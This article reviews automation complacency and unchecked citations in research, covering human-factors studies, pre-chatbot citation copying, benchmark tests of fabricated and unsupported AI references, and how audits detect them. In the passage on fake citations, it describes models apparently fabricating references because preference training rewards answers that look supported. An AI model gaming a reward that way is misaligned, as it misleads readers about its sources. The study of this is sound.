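# Automation complacency and unchecked citations in research since generative AI

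## Citation, checking and automation complacency

Automation complacency is the tendency to check an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, usually because the system has mostly been right. Psychologists first studied it in people who supervise machines, especially pilots. Chatbots built on large language models, which generate text by predicting what is likely to come next, came into general use in late 2022. Researchers have since used them to find, format and insert references, some of which point to works that do not exist. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in the *Nature* feature *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, estimate that at least tens of thousands of publications from 2025 contain invalid references generated by AI. Authors would have caught nearly all of these by looking up every reference before submitting. Many may have failed to do so partly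 because of how people come to trust machines, and partly because of citation habits much older than chatbots.

### What a citation promises

An author who cites a work assures readers that it exists as described and supports the sentence it is attached to. Readers assume both and rarely check, as Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) observe in *GhostCite*, a study of false references in computer science.

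A citation needs two checks. An existence check confirms that the work exists and that the reference describes it correctly. With a library database or a DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers attach to an article), this takes a minute or two and requires no knowledge of the field. But even if the DOI opens the right page, the work may not support the claim. A support check means reading enough of the work to confirm that it does, which can take an afternoon and often requires some expertise.

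References can be wrong in several ways. A metadata error is a wrong detail, such as a year or a page number, in a reference to a real work. An unsupported citation points to a real work that does not back the claim. A fabricated reference, which many writers call "hallucinated", points to a work that does not exist, whether a person or an AI tool produced the reference. Some fabricated references are chimeric, meaning they contain pieces of real ones.

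Chimeric references are hard to spot by eye. Naddaf and Quill examine one that a model generated in a 2025 study. It cites a nonexistent 2022 article on single-session interventions for mental health, by Schleider, Abel and Weisz, in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. Schleider does publish on single-session interventions for teenagers and has written papers with both Abel and Weisz. The volume number fits the year, the page range fits the volume, and the DOI begins like the journal's other DOIs. A specialist might accept this reference more quickly than an outsider would because the names are familiar, but clicking on the DOI, which leads nowhere, would expose it in seconds.

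### Complacency and bias

Researchers long studied complacency separately from automation bias, a closely related problem. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a single account based on attention. Complacency occurs when someone supervising a machine checks too seldom what it is doing. Automation bias occurs when someone making a decision relies on the machine's output instead of looking for information themselves, including when the output is wrong. This bias can produce errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. Pasting an invented reference into a manuscript is an error of commission. Overlooking the most relevant paper in the field because the chatbot did not list it is an error of omission,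 which an audit of the reference list will not reveal.

An author who asks a chatbot for references instead of searching the literature is relying on it to decide what to cite. If the author then doesn't open the references, they are also failing to monitor its output.

Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation complacency occurs under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It occurred in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not overcome it.

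In the classic 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had participants fly a simulation, doing some tasks by hand while an automated system handled the monitoring. Participants also had to notice when the automation failed. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied over time for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting failures. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or variable. So people were able to see the failures, but they missed more of them when the automation's reliability was constant and they had other tasks to do.

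Writing a paper partly resembles a simulator task, because the author's attention is also divided. An author with a deadline has to check references while finishing the argument, redrawing figures and chasing co-authors. But a failure in a simulator can pass while the operator is looking elsewhere, whereas a false reference stays on the page for weeks, through every draft. Divided attention therefore explains an unchecked reference less well than it explains a missed gauge.

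Complacency gets worse when failures are rare. Suppose a tool invents one reference in a hundred, independently each time. An author who checks 50 of its references has about a 60 percent chance of finding nothing wrong (0.99 to the power of 50 is 0.61). An author who finds nothing will reasonably feel that the checking was a waste of time, and learn to stop. Yet a paper that takes 50 references from the same tool has about a 40 percent chance of containing at least one fake, a failure rate that no editor would accept.

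Light checking is not always complacent. If a tool failed once in a million references, an author who spot-checked one in ten would be doing more than enough. By definition, checking is complacent when it falls short of what the error rate and the stakes warrant, so someone has to judge how much checking is warranted. This is easy when checking whether a reference exists, because the check takes a minute and a fabricated reference can lead to a retraction. It is harder when checking whether a paper supports the claim it is cited for. Hardly anyone rereads fifty papers in full to write the opening paragraph of an article, and calling that complacent would mean calling most researchers complacent.

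### Unchecked citation before chatbots

Complaints about unread references are old. Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, warned that cited sources might be "misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary". Mogull quoted this warning at the start of *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (2017).

*Read before you cite!* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2002), the best-known attempt to measure the problem, used misprints in citations to a celebrated 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. About 4,300 papers had cited it, and 196 of those citations contained a misprint. The 196 included only 45 distinct misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. People who mistype a reference independently should seldom make the same mistake, so a repeated misprint suggests that the citing author copied the reference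 from someone else's list.

Their first estimate is simple. Call the total number of misprints T and the number of distinct ones D. Then T − D citers repeated an existing misprint, and so must have copied. Presume the other D innocent, and the share of citers who read the original is at most about D/T, which is 45/196 or 23 percent. Some of those D authors may of course have been copying too, and slipped while doing it. So Simkin and Roychowdhury built a model in which each new citer meets the reference in a paper that already cites the work. With probability R the citer goes to the original, and otherwise copies whatever is printed, misprint included. Either way, the citer introduces a new misprint with some small probability. With N for the total number of citations, the long-run solution is

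R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D),

which gives 22 percent. A correction for the fact that 4,300 citations is still short of the long run brings R down to 17 percent. Their headline figure is about 20 percent.

There are 36 ways to misprint one digit of a four-digit page number (four positions, with nine wrong digits for each), not the 10,000 that Simkin and Roychowdhury cite to show that coincidence is negligible. Typists also make some errors more often than others. A few of the repeated misprints are therefore probably due to chance, which would make the true share of readers somewhat higher than the formula gives. But two in five of the authors who erred gave the same wrong page number, which is too many for chance to explain, so copying must account for most of the pattern.

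It is harder to tell whether the people who copied the reference had also failed to read the paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury acknowledge that an author might take a reference from an unreliable list and still have read the work. But they argue that before the internet, copying a reference took almost as much effort as typing it out from the original, so someone who had read the paper had little reason to copy. They add that anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the misprint.

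That answer is weak for a famous paper. A physicist could have read Kosterlitz and Thouless as a student and, ten years later, copied the volume and page number from another paper's reference list. Simkin and Roychowdhury also define a "reader" very broadly, as anyone who at least consulted a trusted source, such as the original or an authenticated database, when compiling the references. The 20 percent is therefore the share of citers who did something close to checking that the paper existed. The study is good evidence that most citers of a famous paper skipped that check, but much weaker evidence that they had never read the paper.

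Other counts of copying differ widely. Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* describes how Broadus examined 148 papers that cited both a renowned book and an article whose title the book had misquoted. The book's error reappeared in 34 of them, or 23 percent. Hoerman and Nowicke found seven papers that cited Cole and Cole and quoted the same passage from Ortega that Cole and Cole had quoted, and their figures put the copied share at six in seven. In *Theory of citing* (2011), Simkin and Roychowdhury point out that Broadus counted only copying from the book itself, though authors could have copied from a third source. Hoerman and Nowicke's sample was tiny, so one can safely conclude from these studies only that copying was common.

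Misprints don't directly show whether a cited source supports a claim. The best evidence on that comes from medicine, where researchers have compared claims with their cited sources since the 1980s. They use "citation error" for technical slips such as a misspelled name, and "quotation error" for a claim that misrepresents its source. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) pooled 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations and estimated that 16.9 percent were wrong (95 percent confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0). About half of those errors, or 8.0 percent of all quotations, were major, meaning the source seriously failed to match the claim. In one early example, a paper made a strong statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that did not mention the condition. A typical minor error changed "42 abscesses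 in 40 patients" to 42 patients.

Ten years earlier, the same team's *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) had put the total much higher, at 25.4 percent. The difference reflects a change in method rather than an improvement in accuracy. Many of the underlying studies had counted references, although authors often cite a reference more than once. Baethge and Jergas corrected for this in 2025, and the same correction lowers the 2015 estimate to 17.0 percent. They found no trend across quotations published between 1984 and 2022. Results varied enormously between studies, and the team advises against relying on the exact figure. The team is also careful about blame, since authors misread sources, work under time pressure, and revise sentences without updating the references. Because nearly all of these quotations predate chatbots, Baethge and Jergas suggest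 that their estimate may be among the last largely unaffected by AI.

Before chatbots, hundreds of papers cited an article that did not exist. The publisher Elsevier had illustrated its preferred reference format with an invented entry, "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, found 398 records citing it in the Web of Science, a large citation index. Nearly 90 percent were conference papers, and nearly two-thirds of those had appeared in Elsevier's Procedia series. Harzing eventually found a conference template that ended with the Van der Geer entry as a sample. Authors had apparently typed their papers into the template without deleting the sample. Harzing (2019), in *The phantom reference strikes again*, reported that the count had passed 500.

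Some authors seemed to be using the phantom reference as evidence, which is harder to explain than a sample entry left at the end of a document by mistake. Harzing opened 12 of the most-cited papers in the 2017 set, and in eight of them the phantom supported an unrelated statement. Eight of the 11 journal articles she could open from 2018 and 2019 had the same problem. She suspects that numbered references made the error hard to see, and that a bug in the typesetting software may have contributed. Numbering alone might explain it, because a stray entry at the top of the list takes number 1 away from the source the author meant to cite. The phantom was number 1 in six of the eight later articles. Possibly none of these authors chose to cite Van der Geer, but they, the reviewers and the editors all missed the reference, and any one of them would have caught it by checking whether it existed.

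The phantom reference was a rare accident, appearing in fewer than one in 200 of the roughly 85,000 Procedia papers. That false entry came from a template, whereas a chatbot can supply a different one to every author who asks for references.

### How a machine produces a reference

A language model working from memory writes a reference as it writes anything else, by continuing the text in a likely way, because training leaves it with numerical parameters and no catalog of papers. Details that recurred often in the training text tend to be correct, and the model fills in the rest with plausible inventions. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, for 100 computer-science references; 15 were fully correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched nothing. Accuracy began to rise for papers with around 90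 citations, and above roughly 1,200 the model reproduced records almost word for word. Titles and first authors became accurate at far lower citation counts than co-authors and journals, while the accuracy of the year was unrelated to citation count. Niimi suspects that the model guesses the year from when the topic was active. The model can also combine famous papers. It credited Ian Goodfellow and colleagues with a review of generative adversarial nets that seems to merge two of their real papers with the title style of a survey. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because training and evaluation reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty. Niimi's instructions also encouraged guessing, since they demanded a list with no commentary.

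A retrieval-grounded tool searches for documents first and cites what it found. Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, describes one common design in which the system searches an index of scholarly records, labels each result, and has the model draft an answer containing those labels. Ordinary code then compares every label in the draft with the retrieved records, requests a new draft if any label fails to match, and inserts the links and references. The code runs the same way every time, which no instruction to a model can guarantee, and Tay finds that such tools almost never invent a reference. Small errors in the index still get through, as would a fake record that the index had picked up elsewhere. The model can also attach a valid label to a claim that the paper does not support, so the author still has to check each claim against its source.

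Models tend to recall references less reliably on topics with fewer scholarly works, which makes it hard to decide how much to check. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, scored 8,913 references from 38 models on 24 topics for accuracy and relevance. For 16 of the models, they fitted a curve based only on the number of parameters in the model and the number of scholarly works on the topic, which accounts for about 60 percent of the variation. The curve implies that a topic with a tenth as many papers needs a model about twice as large to keep the same quality. The largest model they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. The number of works is a stand-in for training data that nobody outside the companies can inspect, so the causal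 explanation remains unproven, but the quality of the references still varied with the topic.

An author trying out a chatbot will naturally start with papers they already know. These tend to be famous papers, where the model does best. The author forms an accurate impression of how reliable the model is on those papers, then relies on it for obscure ones. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to questions about invented concepts, raises a related worry about medicine and law, where rare terms are common and people turn to a model because they lack the expertise to judge its answers.

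### What would count as complacency

A false reference in a published paper is evidence of complacency if the author could have checked it, had reason to, and did not. Nearly every author could have checked whether the cited work exists. The few exceptions include an old book in a language the author cannot read, or a search that led to a fake record in an index. Someone who searched in good faith and was fooled made a mistake but was not complacent. Authors face more obstacles, such as paywalls, when checking whether a source supports the claim it is cited for.

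Whether authors had reason to check their citations depends on what they knew. In the first months of 2023, an author could fairly say they had taken a chatbot for a kind of search engine and had never heard that it could invent a paper. That excuse grows less believable every year. A subtler kind of ignorance may last longer. Naddaf and Quill describe hurried authors who ask a model only to format a finished list, unaware that it may reword titles, change DOIs or add entries. These authors may have read every paper they meant to cite. They had less reason for suspicion than someone who asks a chatbot to supply the literature, though checking the formatted list would still have been wise.

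Deliberate fraud differs from complacency because it does not involve misplaced trust in a machine. A paper mill, a business that sells authorship of ready-made papers, may not care whether its references exist, and some authors knowingly pad their reference lists with invented sources. Warnings about AI errors might help people who are complacent or unaware of the problem, but would not stop deliberate fraud.

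Some authors never checked references in the first place. Those who copied the misprinted reference to Kosterlitz and Thouless were trusting other physicists, and the reference, though garbled, was to a real paper. If the same people use a chatbot, the same lack of care can put a nonexistent paper into print. They could have checked, had reason to, and did not, so they can be called complacent, but the chatbot's good record may not have changed their behavior at all. Fabricated references could multiply in the literature even if authors checked exactly as often as they did in 2002.

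## How often AI tools give false references when tested

If an author never checks, the number of false references in the finished paper depends on how often the tool supplies them. That rate has fallen steeply. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that more than half of the works it cited did not exist. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) sent the same prompts to recent models and found that the newest ones rarely invented a reference. However, other tests from 2026 found error rates of 30, 50 and 98 percent. Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers asked for, which models they used and what they counted as an error.

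### Tests from 2023 to 2025

Walters and Wilder's 55 percent figure was for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They found 18 percent for its successor, GPT-4. According to Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Chelli and colleagues found in 2024 that only 16 to 20 percent of the DOIs in medical references from chatbots were correct.

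Tools that searched the literature first already gave much better references. In *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, Aljamaan and Malki (2024) gave six chatbots the same ten medical prompts, each requesting ten references. They scored every reference on six bibliographic details and on its relevance to the prompt, giving worse references higher scores. ChatGPT 3.5 and Bing scored 11, Perplexity 7, and the literature-search tools Elicit and SciSpace 1. Google's Bard produced no references. The most common fault was irrelevance. Of the 500 references, 308 were irrelevant to the prompt and 169 had a false title.

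Linardon and colleagues (2025) looked at how the topic affects the rate of false references. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write six literature reviews on three psychiatric disorders. Of the 176 citations, 35 (20 percent) were to works that do not exist. The rate was 6 percent for major depression, which has a very large literature, but 28 percent for binge eating disorder and 29 percent for body dysmorphic disorder. Another 64 citations named a real work but got a detail wrong, often the DOI. Mallett (2025) apparently combined the two groups, which make up 56 percent of the citations, for the news headline *ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time*, though only the first group would have been missing if an author had looked them up.

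### Demanding a fixed number of references

Xu and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They asked 13 models, all released between December 2024 and September 2025, for references in 40 areas of computer science. They required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and forbade explanations, apologies and empty lists, so a model that could recall only six suitable papers still had to list at least 10.

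Xu and colleagues requested 375,440 references this way but could extract only 331,809 because some of the output was malformed. They searched for each title in a computer-science index, in Google Scholar and on the open web. They counted a reference as invalid if no title they found was more than 90 percent similar, which allows a word or two of difference in a long title. Wrong authors or years did not make a reference invalid. Even by this lenient rule, 50.3 percent of the references were invalid. The team rechecked 400 of those by hand and confirmed that 392 were invalid.

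The rates ranged from 14.23 percent for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 to 94.93 percent for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, with GPT-5 at 50.92 percent. They varied almost as much by subject as by model. The average across all 13 models was 29 percent in language processing and 80 percent in digital libraries. DeepSeek's rate was 2.6 percent in computer vision and 52.5 percent in "other" computer science. Every reference Grok 4 Fast gave in artificial intelligence was false, mostly because it combined parts of the example papers in the prompt.

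Recent references were invalid most often, at almost 99 percent of those dated 2025 compared with 28 percent of those dated 2000. This is unsurprising because the models were trained on few papers from 2025, but researchers often want help with papers too new to be in the training data.

False references also varied from run to run, while well-known real papers recurred. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that the models rarely repeated fabrications already circulating in the literature and generally made up new ones. A list of known fakes would therefore catch few of the false references a chatbot goes on to produce.

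Xu and colleagues present their rates as a controlled baseline, since authors usually want a reference for a particular argument and seldom request thirty at once. The fixed quota probably raised the rates. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot produce 36 academic-style documents under citation requirements of varying strictness, then checked the references automatically against three large databases. Stricter requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references. Without constraints, the systems more often made unsupported conceptual claims. The sample is small, and an automatic lookup can mistake an obscure work for a fake one. Still, asking a chatbot to support every sentence with a reference may well produce more fake references.

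*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) suggests that models also invent papers because training on human preferences rewards answers that look supported. If models invented papers only because they could not recall real ones, fabrication should depend only on how hard a citation is to produce. Davis and Mahmoud's result fits either explanation, because a stricter demand also makes the task harder.

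### Tests with search switched on

In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, switching on both online search and step-by-step reasoning barely changed the average rate of invalid references, which went from 52.7 to 54.8 percent. For nine of the 13 models, the rate moved by less than one percentage point. I would not read this as evidence that search fails, because the team reached the models through an intermediary service, whose switches may not match the search in the companies' own products. If the models had really been looking up papers instead of guessing titles, I would expect their error rates to have moved more, in one direction or the other.

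Xu and colleagues also showed the same models 100 references, half of them false, and asked which were real, again with search on. Average accuracy was 38 percent, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The models rejected 70 percent of the real references and accepted more than half of the false ones.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with each company's own search tool turned on. The task was the one that the hurried authors Naddaf and Quill described thought they were handing over, which is formatting a reference to a paper they already had in mind. Each model was given 931 papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, with the prompt "Give me the BibTeX for" followed by the paper's title and first author. (BibTeX is a text format in which many scientists store their references.) Rao and Callison-Burch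 then compared up to nine fields per entry with authoritative records, accepting any genuine version of a paper, such as a preprint.

The models got 83.6 percent of the fields right, but only 50.9 percent of the entries were entirely correct. If errors had occurred independently across the roughly eight fields in each entry, fewer than a quarter of the entries would have been entirely correct, so the errors were clustered. In some entries the author, title and venue were all wrong because the model had substituted a different work. Others had a single error, such as a wrong page number.

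Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones, so the models were still relying on memory even when they could search. Gaps in the search engines' coverage also contributed. Although GPT-5's training data ended in October 2024, its accuracy on artificial intelligence papers fell from 59.7 percent for those from 2025 to 34.6 percent for those from 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute that drop to how recently search engines had indexed the papers. Copying details from publishers' records in a separate step removed many of the errors.

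Most of the failures Rao and Callison-Burch count are metadata errors, which Xu and colleagues ignored. A reference with a real title but the wrong year and pages would pass Xu and colleagues' test. For Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, researchers tested references to news articles. They gave eight AI search engines excerpts from articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. More than 60 percent of the answers were wrong.

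### The newest models

Queen and Zou's study is the best evidence that invented references are becoming rare. They retested 50 widely cited findings about language models, including Walters and Wilder's 55 percent figure, on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Given the original prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely cited anything that did not exist. In a blog post about the study, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) describes the current frontier as "at or approaching zero". By the end of the month, the headline on Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past".

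That goes further than the study does. Queen and Zou call a finding "expired" when the trend across their models has dropped to a fifth of the original effect or less. For a finding of 55 percent, the cutoff would be 11 percent. A finding can expire while individual models still show it strongly, and some models in the study still fabricated references. The finding that models hallucinate in niche subjects had weakened but not expired, which fits what Linardon and colleagues found about less familiar disorders.

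Results are much worse when models work without search and small models are included. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, from September 2026, tested models ranging from flagship systems to small ones that anyone can download, all working from memory. It counted a reference as fabricated if it matched no indexed paper. Fabrication rates ranged from 10.2 to 98.4 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it answered only about half the time, so roughly one in five of the answers it did give contained a fabrication. Only two of the 26 models ever declined to answer. A refusal is much better for an author than a fabricated reference, but a ranking by fabrication rate alone doesn't show how much of a low rate is due to refusals.

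The decline has not been steady either. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) compares successive OpenAI models on legal writing, checking every citation against CourtListener and Westlaw. The fabrication rate fell from around 25 percent with GPT-3.5 to 1.23 percent with GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1. One possible reason is that later models cite less prominent cases. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, which had been cited a median of over 500 times, while for GPT-4o the median was as low as 105. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so a lawyer has more to check even when the error rate stays the same.

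Published rates of false references tend to be out of date by the time they appear. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 published comparisons of language models and finds that the median model was 474 days old at publication. In 2026, 69 percent of the comparisons tested a model at least a year old. Old rates are a poor guide to current tools but a better guide to papers already in print, whose authors also used older models.

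### Real works that do not support the claim

Models invent very few references when they are given a list of real papers to cite from. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose about ten papers from a list in the prompt. For the worst model, 1.2 percent of citations matched nothing on the list, compared with 0.36 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. This agrees with Tay's observation that retrieval-grounded tools almost never make up a reference. However, choosing a real paper is easier than correctly describing what it says.

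Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that commercial legal research tools, which search a case-law database before answering, hallucinated in 17 to 33 percent of responses. They counted a response as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support its claim. A real case cited for something the court never held would count, so the figure does not show how many cases the tools invented. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* nonetheless takes it to mean that fabrication persists even with retrieval.

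Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors: GenAI and Erroneous Medical References* describes an early test of whether the sources that models cite support their medical answers. Even for GPT-4 with retrieval, about 30 percent of statements had no support in the sources provided.

A more recent and more demanding test found a similar rate. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) used 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, continued each one as a conversation, and required a citation in the text for every factual claim. An automated judge fetched the cited material, including full PDFs, and assessed whether it supported the claim. The best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still hallucinated about 30 percent of the time. That figure includes some failed references, but even with web search, claims still often went beyond their sources.

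Queen and Zou's near-zero rate and Fan and colleagues' 30 percent are compatible, because the first measures whether cited papers exist and the second measures whether they support the claims. If a literature review made 40 claims with 40 citations, all to real papers, and 12 of those papers did not say what the review claimed, its error rate would be zero for existence and 30 percent for support. Fan and colleagues also chose hard questions and let early mistakes carry over into later answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 is older than the models that did best for Queen and Zou. A newer model might well do better on the same questions.

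Baethge and Jergas estimated that 16.9 percent of quotations in medical papers were wrong before chatbots. That figure is only loosely comparable with Fan and colleagues' 30 percent, because Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions, while the medical authors were writing about their own fields. Both rates are too high to justify citing a paper without reading it.

### What rarer fakes do to checking

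If it takes one minute to check that a reference exists, an author using GPT-3.5 in 2023 would have found a fake about every two minutes, and few people could keep trusting a tool after that. If only one reference in a thousand is fake, an author would have to check for almost 17 hours on average to find one, so most authors will never find any.

An author who knew that the rate of false references was low could reasonably check fewer references to see whether they exist. But authors usually do not know the rate, because it depends on the model, whether search actually ran, and how obscure or recent the topic is, and a chatbot's answer looks much the same in every case.

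Checking whether a source supports a claim takes longer than checking whether the source exists, but it finds problems more often. If three claims in ten lack support and each cited paper takes half an hour to read, an author will find about one problem for every 100 minutes of work. Existence checks find errors at the same rate when one reference in a hundred is fake. When fakes are rarer than that, reading the sources catches more errors per hour than clicking on links. If only 10 percent of claims lacked support, the break-even point would be one fake in 300.

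Clicking the link is probably the check most authors will keep, though, because it is so much easier. In May 2026, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* warned that people might stop checking facts if AI becomes accurate often enough. With citations, authors may judge its accuracy by the wrong test. Someone who opens fifty links and finds fifty real papers has good reason to trust the tool about which papers exist, but has learned almost nothing about whether it describes them correctly.

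## How an audit decides that a reference does not exist

No database lists every work ever written, so a failed search cannot prove that a cited work does not exist. A reference is unmatched if the audit could not find it in its databases. Someone may have made the work up, but it may also be a thesis that no index covers, or a program may have garbled its title while reading the PDF.

The way auditors classify citations they cannot resolve can change the reported fabrication rate more than a hundredfold. *The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026) reported in January that 17.0 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers about AI could not be resolved. In November, İlter rechecked the same papers, found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14 percent), and withdrew the earlier figure.

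### Extracting, parsing and searching

Auditors first extract the reference list from the paper. A PDF stores characters and their positions on the page, so software has to work out where each reference begins and ends. GROBID, a widely used open-source program for this, often loses part of a list that runs over several pages. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found in *HalluCitation Matters* that it sometimes returned only about 10 references from a paper with 50. The audit would miss a fabricated reference among the other 40.

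Publishers' own data has errors too. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) used the records of the ACM, a computing society that publishes journals and proceedings. They hand-checked 828 references whose listed authors seemed not to match the cited paper. Of these, 229 were correct in the PDF and wrong only in the ACM's data. One record had turned the surname Chesñevar into "Ches nevar".

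The next step is parsing, which splits each reference into title, authors, venue, year and identifier. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) found that a parser with fixed rules got the authors right 85.6 percent of the time. Having a language model reread the text raised this to 98.2 percent. When the model also had an image of the page, it got 98.5 percent of titles right. That still leaves about 15 misread titles in every 1,000 references, while at İlter's corrected rate only one or two of the 1,000 would be fabricated.

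To search for a reference, Xu and colleagues first check a store of their own earlier results, then query the indexes and the open web. If none of these sources has a match, a language model parses the original text again, in case the title was misread, and the search restarts. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, matched 95.1 percent of references on the first attempt, using two large free indexes. Removing non-academic sources and rereading the remaining titles cut the unmatched share from 4.9 to 1.54 percent, before they tried Google Scholar. More than two-thirds of the apparent failures were therefore ordinary references that the software had mishandled or should not have searched for.

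The real works that remain unmatched tend to be workshop papers, theses, technical reports and articles in journals that the big indexes don't cover.

### Scoring the title

Search engines return near matches, so the auditor needs a rule for how near is near enough. Most audits use the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one title into the other. Call this number d, and the length of the longer title L. Then

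similarity = 1 − d/L,

which is 1 for identical titles and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

Xu and colleagues found the following title in 16 different papers:

- Cited: "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift"
- Actual: "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty"

If we ignore capitals, turning the cited title into the actual one takes 33 single-character edits, 16 to insert "data processing" and a space, and 17 to delete "under data shift" and the space before it. The longer title has 78 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 33/78, or 0.58.

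Sakai and colleagues use the same 0.9 threshold as Xu and colleagues, which allows seven edits in a title of this length. The AugMix reference fails by a wide margin, although the paper is real and well known. The wrong title probably came from OpenReview, the website that hosts the conference's papers, whose "cite" button was supplying it. The same reference would have fared better under İlter's January thresholds, which classed 85 percent and above as valid and anything from 50 to 85 percent as a sloppy reference to a real work.

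There is a reasonable case for a cutoff of 0.9, since only 0.4 percent of the references that Xu and colleagues took from published papers scored below it, compared with about half of those their chatbots produced. But the rule can wrongly reject short titles, because three misread characters are enough to put a 20-character title below the cutoff.

A search by title alone also misses any false reference with a real title. Of the 30 fabricated references that Denny and colleagues confirmed, 17 combined a real title with at least some invented authors.

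### When a correct identifier confirms a false reference

One of those 17 is a chimeric reference to "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", a 2023 conference paper about AI code generation. The title, conference and DOI are correct. The reference lists the authors as David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox, who are all prominent in computing education, but none of them wrote the paper, and they published nothing together that year. Anyone who clicks the DOI will find a real paper with the right title, and may well stop there and miss the error because they haven't compared the authors.

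İlter's January program could make a cruder version of the same mistake. It scored a reference as a 100 percent match if the DOI opened any page, without checking what the page contained, so an invented article with an unrelated paper's DOI would have counted as valid. For the November audit, İlter compared the title registered under each identifier with the title in the reference, which exposes identifiers taken from other papers. This doesn't settle every case, because two of the chimeric references İlter found carried the identifier of the paper they distorted.

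Comparing authors as well as titles helps a great deal in identifying fabricated references. In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested their checker on 100 fabricated references that GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, had found in papers at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The titles averaged 62 out of 100 for similarity to the closest real paper, while the author lists averaged 8. The checker flagged 94 of the 100 references.

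The six it missed show how much the result depends on small choices in the formula. The title counts for 60 percent of the score, the authors for 25 and the venue for 15, and a reference passes if it scores at least 80. If the software cannot read the authors or the venue, it uses the title's score in their place. A fabricated reference with a real title and unreadable authors and venue therefore scores 100. Two of the six passed with no authors to compare.

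Comparing authors also produces false alarms, because of nicknames, transliterations and shortened author lists. İlter found a reference that credited a 2023 *Nature* feature by Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden to "Jo, A." Software had probably taken this seemingly invented name from the picture credit for the feature's illustrator, Pawel Jońca. An auditor must also find the real paper before comparing authors. Five of İlter's chimeric references had titles so altered that the search did not find the work they were based on.

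### Review by hand

Most flags turn out to be wrong once a person checks them. For Xu and colleagues, 16 research assistants spent about a month checking 2,530 flagged references, each at least twice. Of these, 1,301 were real papers and 490 were websites, blogs or software. They judged the other 739 invalid, including 136 real papers cited with seriously wrong details and 603 references, or 24 percent of the flags, that nobody could trace. Denny and colleagues began with 464 suspicious references and ended with 30, using a stricter test that required both a failed search and a demonstrably false detail, such as a page range where no article begins.

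Reviewers normally see only the references that the software has flagged, so they cannot catch the fabrications it missed. Xu and colleagues did check 400 of the references their software had accepted, and found no errors. But a sample of that size cannot rule out a true error rate as high as about 0.75 percent. Across the 2.2 million references they examined, that rate would mean some 16,500 invalid references, over 20 times as many as they confirmed, though there is no reason to think the number is anywhere near that large.

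### How 17 percent became 0.14 percent

İlter set the program's thresholds in January using a hand-checked sample of 100 citations, but then reported the program's flags unchanged. The program extracted 5,514 citations and labeled 939 of them (17.0 percent) "phantoms".

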